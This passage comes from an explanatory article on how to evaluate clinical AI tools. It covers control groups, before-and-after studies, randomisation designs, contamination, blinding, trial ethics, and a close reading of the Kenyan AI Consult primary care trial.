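In the invented ward, the control group would match the left-hand column of the table and the other group the right-hand column. The control group shows how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. The difference between the groups, 16 deteriorations against 7, shows the alert's effect. If the hospital repeats the comparison a year later and 40% of flagged control patients deteriorate instead of 60%, the alerts can't be the reason, so patients or practice must have changed. A real hospital would need far more than 100 patients in each group to rule out chance.

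*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that developers can safely retrain the model on data from such a control group. Running the model silently before launch also measures its accuracy without its predictions affecting care, but only for that period. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a less demanding check that gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. Its algorithm tests interventions on a set number of cases, and a hospital could repeat it from time to time.

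Running randomised trials in routine care is technically possible. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes how researchers on the PRECISE trial built a prediction model and random assignment into a hospital's record system, using components already supplied by Epic, the system's vendor. Other hospitals that use Epic could adapt these components. But by 2024, researchers had run only 26 randomised trials of AI algorithms in the United States.

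Ansari and colleagues raise the ethical objection that once clinicians have built an alert into their work, hiding it may put patients at risk or leave them with less than their share of attention. This is a serious objection to switching off an alert that has been shown to help. It is much weaker when the tool is new, because nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with it, and a hospital that introduces software ward by ward is already leaving some patients without it. The best time to randomise is therefore at launch. The objection still applies to later checks for drift, which are needed when staff have come to depend on the alert.

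Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the figures by calculation instead. Their method starts from the change in the overall rate of bad events that the model causes, divides it by the share of patients flagged, and subtracts the result from the observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate. On the invented ward, the overall rate fell from 16% to 7%, a change of −9 percentage points, and the model flagged 20% of patients:

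15% − (−9% ÷ 20%) = 15% + 45% = 60%

This recovers the true figure, but the −9 is hard to know without a control group. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many more patients get the treatment and how well the treatment works in them. This requires data on every factor that affects both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and nobody can test whether the data include all of them. The method recovered the right values in simulations, where the researchers knew how the patients had been generated, but a hospital doesn't have that knowledge about real patients. The method also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas many hospital alerts update their scores all day.

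Doctors treat people who look ill, so a model given data on which patients were treated will typically learn to associate treatment with danger. It then raises its risk estimate for the patients whom treatment is protecting.

### Comparing before with after

Most hospitals switch a tool on for everyone instead of randomising, then compare patients from before with patients from after. This is cheap, and it can show that staff changed what they did, that outcomes changed, and that nothing went badly wrong. It can't show by itself that the tool caused the changes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists the main threats to these comparisons as confounding (other differences between the two periods), long-term trends, and regression to the mean.

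Regression to the mean can make outcomes appear to improve through luck alone. Suppose a hospital's death rate varies between 2% and 3% from year to year for no particular reason. After a year at 3%, alarmed managers buy an alert system. The death rate will probably be lower the next year whatever they bought, because the bad year was partly chance.

Researchers can correct for a trend by projecting it forward. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports that deaths at one hospital fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after it set up such a team, or 139 fewer deaths than expected at the old rate. Adjusting for the trend of the previous three years raised the estimate to 264. The death rate had evidently been rising, so the simple comparison may have understated the benefit. The adjusted estimate is still uncertain, because one change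 of assumption nearly doubled it and it depends on a guess that the old trend would have continued.

A change in practice can also affect the number of deaths in ways that are hard to interpret. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas of a British hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263). Over the same period, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. The later patients may have been sicker, which would make the fall in deaths more impressive. Or the team may have prompted more conversations about dying, which could change the treatment patients chose and where they spent their last days.

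A stronger design compares patients who score just below and just above the threshold for an alert. Stanford Hospital alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index reached 65, and the two then met and worked through a checklist. A patient who scores 64 is about as ill as one who scores 66, but only the second sets off the alert, so the comparison comes close to a randomised trial, at least for patients near the threshold. The Stanford study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, found that patients just above the threshold had a significantly lower risk of needing more intensive care or an emergency response. Measured patient characteristics showed no jump at the threshold that could explain this.

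*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomisation where it is ethical and affordable. Otherwise it suggests threshold comparisons like Stanford's, statistical forecasts of what would have happened without the tool, or a staggered launch, with hospitals still waiting for the tool as the comparison group.

### Fewer deaths in New Jersey

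A large 2026 study shows how many questions a before-and-after comparison can leave unanswered. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, linked the Epic Deterioration Index to its rapid response teams, first at one teaching hospital and then at ten others. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues reported the results in *NEJM AI*.

The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends a notification directly to the team's phones when a score rises above 60. The software withholds the notification if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

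The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. The share of hospital stays in which someone called the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjusting for differences in patients' risk, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%.

Pennic calls this an 18% cut in mortality, but the 18% is a reduction in the odds of death, not the death rate. If 23.1% of patients would have died without the programme, cutting the odds by 18% means about 19.8% die with it. That is 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, compared with 45 in the raw figures. The raw figures amount to a 24% reduction in the odds, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. The later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with, and they may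 have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

Even 33 per 1,000 would be a very large benefit for an alert. Calls to the team rose by about 12 per 100 high-risk stays, while deaths fell by 3 to 5 per 100. If the extra calls explained the whole fall, the teams would have saved a life for every three or four extra patients they saw. Some of the benefit could have come from teams getting earlier to patients they would have seen anyway, but it seems more likely that other things contributed.

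The researchers also credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record system and the automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". This assumes the programme as a whole saved lives, which is likely but not certain, because hospital care may have been improving for unrelated reasons.

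Two further explanations concern how patients and deaths were counted. Patients were classed as "high-risk" if their score passed a threshold, and the score depends on what nurses measure and record. If training led nurses to check patients more often, they might have caught brief spikes in people who were not very ill. The high-risk group would then have included more mild cases, and its death rate would have fallen without anyone being saved, just as cancer survival rates rise when a tool finds harmless growths. Risk adjustment would correct for only part of this. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so moving patients to hospice care earlier would have lowered the figure.

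Other evidence on such alerts is mixed. The Stanford result suggests that acting on this index can help, though its outcome was escalation of care and not death alone. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* describes a hospital where automated alerts seemed to add nothing to the existing rapid response system, and many went off for patients who may not have been deteriorating.

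According to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, the New Jersey paper ends by calling for research into which parts of the team's response rescue patients. A hospital group could also test what the notifications themselves contribute by keeping the training and on-screen scores everywhere, randomly choosing which high scores are sent to the team's phones, and counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened.

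## Whom to randomise, and how to keep the groups apart

If the New Jersey hospitals sent only a random half of their high scores to the rapid response teams, they would be randomising patients. The same staff would look after both halves, so anything they learned from the alerts would also help the patients whose scores they never received. Researchers can limit this by randomising doctors, wards or clinics, but then they need more patients, and the two groups of doctors or clinics may differ from the start.

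### Patients, clinicians, wards or clinics

Randomising individual patients usually requires the fewest participants. Each doctor treats some patients with the tool and some without, so an unusually good doctor helps both groups equally. The Taipei heart trial used this design. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, recommend it because trials of AI tend to have many patients but few doctors. Of the seven trials they reviewed, five had between four and eight clinicians.

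With so few doctors, random assignment can't make the groups alike. Suppose researchers split three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three. Of the 20 possible splits, 18 put two seniors in one group and one in the other, and the other 2 splits put all three seniors in the same group. Genin and Grote describe a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which less experienced doctors gained a lot from AI and experienced ones gained little, so a lopsided split could make the same tool look excellent or useless.

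The main drawback of randomising patients is contamination, which happens when the control group is exposed to the tool or to what others learned from it. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, a plan for testing alerts against unnecessary antipsychotic drugs, describes how a doctor who learns from an alert that ordering the drug is wrong, or merely a nuisance, may stop ordering it for control patients too.

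Giving one doctor both intervention and control patients can also be unsafe. A family doctor who got a warning about one patient may assume that another has no problem because no warning came, when that patient is in the control group. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* gives this as a reason to randomise doctors instead of patients.

Randomising clinicians avoids both problems, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this in their Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Such a trial has to be larger, by a factor called the design effect, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Some patients also see doctors from both groups. In an earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had to leave out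 1,166 visits that involved clinicians from both groups, mostly because of shift changes.

A doctor with the tool may also discuss a hard case with a colleague who doesn't have it, so the tool's advice may reach the control group. To prevent this kind of mixing, *An open cluster-randomized, 18-month trial*, which tested visits to teach family doctors about prescribing guidelines, randomised whole practices. Randomising by hospital ward separates the groups only partly, since wards often share night staff and pass patients to one another.

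Randomising larger units leaves fewer of them, so each one's peculiarities matter more. Korom and colleagues worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Because its branches serve quite different populations, Penda gave the tool to half of the clinicians within each clinic, accepting some risk that those clinicians would influence their colleagues.

### How contamination shrinks an effect

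In an invented example, 20% of patients get a wrong prescription without a tool and 12% with it, so the true difference is 8 percentage points. The table shows the difference a trial would measure if the control group also got some of that benefit.

| Share of the benefit reaching the control group | Wrong prescriptions, control group | Measured difference | Patients needed, relative to no contamination |
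|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 8.0 points | 1.0 |
| 10% | 19.2% | 7.2 points | 1.2 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 5.6 points | 2.0 |
| 50% | 16.0% | 4.0 points | 4.0 |

The last column rises quickly because the number of patients needed grows roughly with the square of the shrinkage, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a proposed rule that randomising groups is justified when contamination would otherwise exceed 30%. By this arithmetic, the rule makes sense if randomising groups would no more than double the size of the trial. If it would increase the size by only half, randomising groups requires fewer patients once contamination exceeds about 18%. There is a case for randomising groups even below these thresholds, because a bigger trial makes a diluted effect easier to detect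 but does not correct the dilution. At 30% contamination, even a huge trial would estimate the benefit at 5.6 points instead of 8.

Korom and colleagues observed the learning directly. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a red alert for a serious problem. For clinicians in the control group, it recorded the alerts without showing them. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks, while in the control group it stayed at 45% to 50%. The clinicians with the tool had evidently learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert. If Penda had randomised patients instead of clinicians, they would have carried that habit over to control patients. There was little sign that the habit spread to colleagues in the same clinics.

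A trial can also measure contamination by randomising twice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that patients of a Chinese hospital could consult before their appointment. The researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 doctors, then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked with those doctors online. Patients of the other 62 doctors did not get the chatbot. If seeing chatbot users had changed how the chosen doctors practised, their patients without the chatbot would have received different care from the patients of the other 62 doctors. The trial found no such difference.

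This result is reassuring only for tools that doctors rarely encounter. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which the hospital offered it, so about one in twelve of a chosen doctor's online bookings was with a patient who had used it. A doctor who reads an AI model's comments on every set of notes has far more chances to learn from the model.

Genin and Grote's advice to randomise patients therefore suits some tools better than others. The Taipei software finds patterns in heart recordings that most doctors can't see, so they probably learn little from one patient's alert that they can use with the next. AI Consult reminds clinicians to record vital signs or reconsider an antibiotic, and they can easily remember to do this for patients they see without it. Randomising clinicians also balances their experience reasonably well when there are around a hundred of them, as at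 Penda.

### Control doctors with their own chatbots

Doctors in the control group may use AI from outside the trial. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* by the American Medical Association (AMA), 72% of the US doctors surveyed in early 2026 used AI for at least one task in their practice, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports an estimate by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, that 40% of US doctors use its product daily.

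In the prescribing example, suppose 90% of doctors in one group use the new tool, while 40% of the control group use an equally effective chatbot. The measured difference is then 8 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 4 points. If 90% of both groups used AI, the measured difference would be zero, even though AI was preventing many wrong prescriptions.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know what it adds to the way its doctors already work, including their use of chatbots, so 4 points is the right answer for that hospital. Testing whether AI advice helps at all requires a control group that doesn't use any.

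A control group that uses no language models is easier to arrange in an exercise than in a clinic. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a coordinator watched the control students to make sure they used books and websites but no language models, but nobody can watch a hundred doctors for months. A ban might also give control patients worse care than they would have had outside the trial, which would be hard to defend. Chen and colleagues worked at a hospital whose mostly rural patients had little experience of AI, so outside use would hardly dilute the effect. There are fewer such places every year, and a result from one may not apply elsewhere.

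Another approach is to record who used AI and compare users with non-users. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) did this as an extra analysis in a trial of 101 doctors working through written cases, and warned that the result does not show cause and effect. Doctors may turn to AI when a case is hard or when they are less skilled, so the two groups may differ in ways that randomisation would tend to balance.

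A better correction compares the groups as randomised and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in rates of use. In the prescribing example this gives 4 ÷ 0.50 = 8 points, the true effect. Chen and colleagues did a version of this and found that offering a chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 points, which corresponds to about 27 points among the patients who used it. The method assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. If control doctors use their own chatbots, it also assumes that those chatbots work as well as the tool on trial.

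### Switching on the tool in stages

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool and switches to it at a different time, in random order. Snooks and colleagues used this design in Wales, where general practices received risk-prediction software one after another. The design appeals to organisations that want the tool everywhere eventually but can't train all their staff at once. Each site is also compared with itself before the switch, so lasting differences between sites matter less.

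Because sites start without the tool and get it later, anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the tool. In this invented example, complications fall by one percentage point every quarter for unrelated reasons, and the tool has no effect.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10%, no tool | 9%, tool | 8%, tool | 7%, tool |
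| Hospital B | 10%, no tool | 9%, no tool | 8%, tool | 7%, tool |
| Hospital C | 10%, no tool | 9%, no tool | 8%, no tool | 7%, tool |

The average complication rate is 7.7% with the tool and 9.3% without it, so a useless tool seems to prevent a sixth of complications. Statisticians correct for this by comparing hospitals within the same quarter. In quarter 2, Hospital A has the same rate as B and C, and in quarter 3, A and B have the same rate as C, so the apparent benefit disappears.

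This correction assumes that, without the tool, complications would have changed by the same amount at every hospital. If Hospital C lost several nurses in quarter 3 and its complication rate rose to 11%, the tool would look 3 points better than no tool in that quarter. Including more hospitals would reduce the effect of such chance events. An ordinary trial, in which half the hospitals have the tool throughout and half never do, is also less affected by trends, because it compares equal numbers of hospitals with and without the tool in every quarter.

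Tools that take time to learn are also harder to evaluate. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult cut treatment errors by about 4% in its first month and by 13% in the following seven weeks, after Penda had made the software faster and begun coaching its clinicians. In a stepped-wedge trial, the last sites to switch would contribute only early weeks, when staff were still learning the tool, and an analysis that assumed a constant effect could misjudge the tool's effect once staff are used to it.

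A hospital could also turn a tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. The staff and the kinds of patient would be the same in both conditions, and a slow trend would affect both about equally. But staff would still remember in the off weeks what they learned in the on weeks, so this design has the same contamination problem as randomising patients.

### Who can be kept in the dark

Blinding means hiding from people which group a patient is in. Drug trials do it with dummy pills. But as *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system to improve patient care* acknowledges, a doctor who sees a reminder on the screen knows that the patient is in the group with the tool.

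Doctors who know which group they are in may behave differently. Control doctors who want to beat the machine may take extra care, which would hide some of the tool's benefit. Genin and Grote discuss this as the John Henry effect, named after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. Doctors with the tool may concentrate harder because it is new, or relax because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks, so that the novelty wears off, and tracking how the effect changes.

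Researchers can also make the two groups' work more alike. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* describes a trial of software that helps doctors judge whether patients with dementia are fit to drive. Doctors in both groups had to enter the same clinical data, so neither filling in a checklist nor being observed could explain the difference between the groups.

Even when doctors know whether they are using the tool, other people in the trial can be kept unaware. In the Kenyan trial, the patients, the staff who phoned them afterwards and the doctors who judged the outcomes did not know who had used the tool. This matters most for outcomes that require judgement, such as whether a patient's symptoms had resolved, because expectations can influence them, whereas they don't affect whether a death appears in a registry.

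Blinding the doctor is harder. Wang and colleagues tried to do it in a 2020 trial of software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. They gave the control group a sham system that marked bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. In both groups, a second doctor watched the software's screen and pointed out its marks with a laser pointer. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared doctors who had help with doctors whom the researchers deliberately distracted, which would exaggerate the software's benefit and put patients at unnecessary risk.

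The objection seems right even though real software also raises false alarms, because a doctor with the real system gets useful alerts too, while a doctor with the sham gets only the distraction. Genin and Grote suggest having a human expert in another room produce the control group's alerts, so that the doctor can't tell whether a person or a machine is helping. Such a trial shows whether AI help is better than human help, but it needs a third group with no help to show whether AI is better than nothing.

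### A trial in which cardiologists could not tell

A heart scan trial successfully blinded its doctors by comparing software with people who did the same job. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used 3,495 echocardiograms that a Los Angeles hospital had recorded in 2019. Normally a sonographer, an ultrasound technician, traces the outline of the heart's main pumping chamber to estimate the ejection fraction. A cardiologist checks the tracing and corrects it if necessary. The trial randomly assigned each scan to a sonographer or AI for the first tracing.

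The two groups' tracings had to look alike, so the researchers had the software trace only one heartbeat per recording, as a busy sonographer would, although it could trace every one. They also matched the proportion of tracings in each group that used one view of the heart rather than two. After each scan, the cardiologists guessed whether the software or a sonographer had made the tracing. They were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure for the rest, which is only slightly better than chance.

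| | AI traced first | Sonographer traced first |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,740 | 1,755 |
| Cardiologist changed the estimate by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average gap between the final estimate and an earlier cardiologist's | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Cardiologist's median time per scan | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

He and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was not worse than sonographers, and found it was better on the main measure, the share of estimates that cardiologists changed substantially. The weakness of this measure is that people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The cardiologists' final estimates were on average within 4 points of the tracing in front of them, but 6 to 7 points from the estimate that another cardiologist had made in 2019. The 2019 estimate is a fairer comparison because it did not depend on the trial's tracings, and AI's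 advantage is less than half as large when measured against it. The final estimate differed from it by more than 5 points in 50.1% of scans when AI traced first and in 54.5% when a sonographer did.

The scans were old, so the trial could not affect any patient's treatment or outcome. The software is also several years old. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review, describes a later test on 602 scans, in which software measured 23 features of the heart. Its measurements differed less from those of each of three human readers than the readers' measurements differed from one another. The 2023 trial is still a useful example of how to blind doctors, but its method works only when a person already does the same task and gives the result in the same form. It would not work for an alert that recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes, because no person normally produces anything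 like that.

### Is it fair to withhold the tool?

Medical ethicists commonly require equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which group in a trial will do better. Without that uncertainty, a doctor would knowingly be giving some patients worse care. Equipoise is usually interpreted as uncertainty among experts as a whole, so a doctor with a private hunch can still take part.

A trial of an accurate tool can pass this test, because equipoise is about patients' health, which an accurate tool may not improve, as with the clot model in Nashville. For most AI tools, until someone has measured outcomes, it is genuinely uncertain whether control patients are being deprived of something better.

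The sham colonoscopy system is different because nobody thought that misleading a doctor might be good for a patient. Stepped-wedge trials are a harder case, because if experts already know that a tool helps, it is hard to justify making some sites wait, and if they don't know, it is hard to justify installing it everywhere. These trials are easiest to defend when an organisation has already decided to install the tool but can't do it everywhere at once, since drawing lots is then at least as fair as any other way of choosing which sites wait.

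Not everyone accepts equipoise as the test of whether a trial is ethical. Hey, London and colleagues, in *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, argue that no framework is better than equipoise for justifying patients' participation in research. In the same debate, Annette Rid and Franklin Miller reply that research ethics need not follow the norms of ordinary care. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* takes a middle position, arguing that when equipoise is doubtful or absent, researchers should say so openly and judge the trial by what randomisation would mean for the people in it. The dispute matters little for a new, unproven tool, but it matters a good deal when researchers later check for drift, because by then there may be good evidence that the tool works.

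### Who has to agree

In a drug trial, the patient who receives the drug gives consent. When researchers randomise doctors, the tool changes the doctor's work, but any harm falls on the patient, who may not know about the trial. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* notes that researchers rarely identify health workers as participants, although trials often aim to change their behaviour.

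The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) was the first international guidance on the ethics of trials that randomise groups. Under the statement, researchers should explain why they are randomising groups rather than individuals, and get consent where possible. Patients are often asked to consent only to the collection of their data, not to the intervention. If a whole clinic has switched to a tool, a patient who objects may be able to avoid it only by going elsewhere.

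Doctors, by contrast, can easily refuse to take part, but their refusal affects other people. *Ethical issues in implementation research* argues that a professional who opts out may deny patients a benefit, and so should have a strong reason, such as a belief that the trial puts patients at significant risk. This argument is weaker for an unproven tool than for training in care already known to work. If experts are uncertain whether the tool will benefit patients, a doctor who declines isn't clearly depriving patients of anything.

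The two Kenyan studies both took place at Penda's clinics but handled consent differently. For Korom and colleagues' study, an ethics committee accepted the general consent form that patients already sign, because Penda was introducing the tool in stages anyway and the researchers used only routine data. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from both clinicians and patients. This is more respectful, but it complicates the trial, since in 570 cases the patient saw a clinician who had not consented.

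The consent process can also bias a trial. If the trial randomises doctors first and then asks patients to join, people who distrust AI may refuse more often when they learn that their doctor uses it. The patients in the two groups would then differ systematically. To prevent this, recruiters can give every patient the same information about the trial and ask for consent before anyone, including the recruiter, knows whether that patient's doctor has the tool.

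## How many patients a trial needs: the Kenyan primary care trial

Agweyu and colleagues handled most of these problems well in their trial of AI Consult. They randomised clinicians, kept patients and the people judging outcomes from knowing which clinicians had the tool, and followed almost everyone for two weeks. They enrolled 9,691 patients, which was too few to tell whether the tool helps people recover. An earlier study at the same clinics rated only 5,666 visits and found clearly fewer mistakes among clinicians who had the tool. The two results are compatible because mistakes are common in primary care and bad outcomes are rare, and detecting a change in something rare takes far more patients.

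### What the researchers did

Penda Health's clinics treat everyday illness, most often infections. Their clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and usually work without a doctor on hand. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics took part in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 52 to use AI Consult, while the other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off.

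AI Consult sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM that is now well behind the company's best. The clinician doesn't have to ask for advice. A green mark means the model found no problem, yellow means a minor one, and red means a critical one. The clinician can follow, adapt or ignore the advice.

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. Treatment failure is mostly a patient outcome, but it includes some process measures, because an inappropriate prescription also counts as a safety event.

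### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool. But the trial's main result is an odds ratio adjusted for each patient's clinic and clinician, which was 0.77, in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

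The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If clinicians with the tool worked more often in clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it is. In this invented example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures in both clinics:

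| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,500 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 35 of 3,500 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 5,000 (2.1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

Agweyu and colleagues do not report failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. A few busy clinicians may also have contributed. In the raw totals, a clinician with 300 patients counts ten times as much as one with 30, but the adjusted analysis narrows that gap. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) explain in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that an odds ratio calculated within clinicians also differs from one calculated across all patients. With an outcome this rare, the difference is small and would not by itself move a ratio across 1.

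The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because 103 clinicians are too few for chance to even out the considerable differences between the 16 clinics. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw counts. When the researchers also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience, the ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03.

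In another analysis, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so when that average favours the tool, most clinics' estimates will too. The 14 estimates are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, and they support the tool less strongly than the count suggests.

### "A 23% decrease" and "no benefit"

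NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant because failures were so rare. In the trial, failures were slightly more common with the tool. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which estimates what the researchers would have seen if the two groups had worked in similar clinics. With a p-value of 0.13, the estimated decrease could be due to chance, though NPR's wording implies that it is real and merely unproven.

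Other accounts made the results look less favourable. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, used the headline that the tool "Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care". The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0% without the adjusted ratio, so a reader could easily conclude that patients did a little worse with the tool.

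Both ends of the interval matter when a clinic decides whether to install the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A clinic that would install it only if it prevented at least 20 failures per 1,000 can decide against it, because that is more than the range allows. The result doesn't settle the decision for a clinic that would be satisfied with three fewer failures, because the range includes both that benefit and no benefit.

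A result that is not significant is evidence against a useful effect only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. If a much bigger trial had found a ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.03, the result would also be "not significant", but it would mean that the tool makes almost no difference to treatment failure. The Kenyan interval still includes much larger benefits. It is more informative about harm, because even its upper end would mean only one or two extra failures per 1,000 patients.

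### Patients left out after assignment

Agweyu and colleagues describe their main analysis as intention to treat, which usually means comparing everyone in the randomised groups. But the analysis covers 9,347 of the 10,591 eligible patients who had agreed to take part.

| Reason for leaving the patient out | With the tool | Without the tool | Group unclear or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a clinician who had not joined the trial | – | – | 570 |
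| Saw clinicians from both groups | – | – | 306 |
| No matching medical record | – | – | 13 |
| Saw several clinicians from the same group | 130 | 124 | – |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 | – |
| Withdrew | 4 | 7 | – |

The 570 patients in the first row never belonged to either group, so leaving them out does little harm. Leaving out the patients who saw more than one clinician is more of a concern. Many did so because of a shift change or a follow-up review, and some may have been sicker than average. The tool could also have caused some of these exclusions, for example if a red alert prompted a clinician to ask a colleague to see the patient. The numbers in these rows are similar, at 130 and 124, which suggests that this did not happen often. Counting each patient in the group of the first clinician who saw them would have avoided the problem.

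The paper is also inconsistent about whether the main analysis included the 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups. They were included according to the methods section but excluded according to the flow chart.

The researchers lost 61 patients to follow-up with the tool and 29 without it. Together these were fewer than 1% of all patients, which is very good for telephone follow-up. If treatment had failed for all 61 and none of the 29, the failure rates would be 3.4% with the tool and 2.0% without it. If it had failed for all 29 and none of the 61, they would be 2.1% with the tool and 2.6% without it. Neither extreme is likely, but when only 2% of patients have the outcome, even losses this small could in principle change the result.

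A faulty setting gave control clinicians access to AI Consult in 45 visits. That is too few to matter much, though such contamination would tend to make a benefit harder to detect.

### Better notes, but many warnings not followed

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult, with odds ratios of 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the note. All three intervals were well above 1. Some of this difference may come from fuller notes rather than better care, because the tool checks the notes and prompts clinicians to add whatever is missing.

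The experts then reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of these (716 minus 195), the clinician had followed the advice only in part or ignored it. In the experts' opinion, clinicians often saw good advice and did not fully use it.

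The researchers also checked how clinicians handled a few common conditions:

| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Malaria drugs prescribed after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
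| Of those, started on treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Young children referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| Patients classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) |

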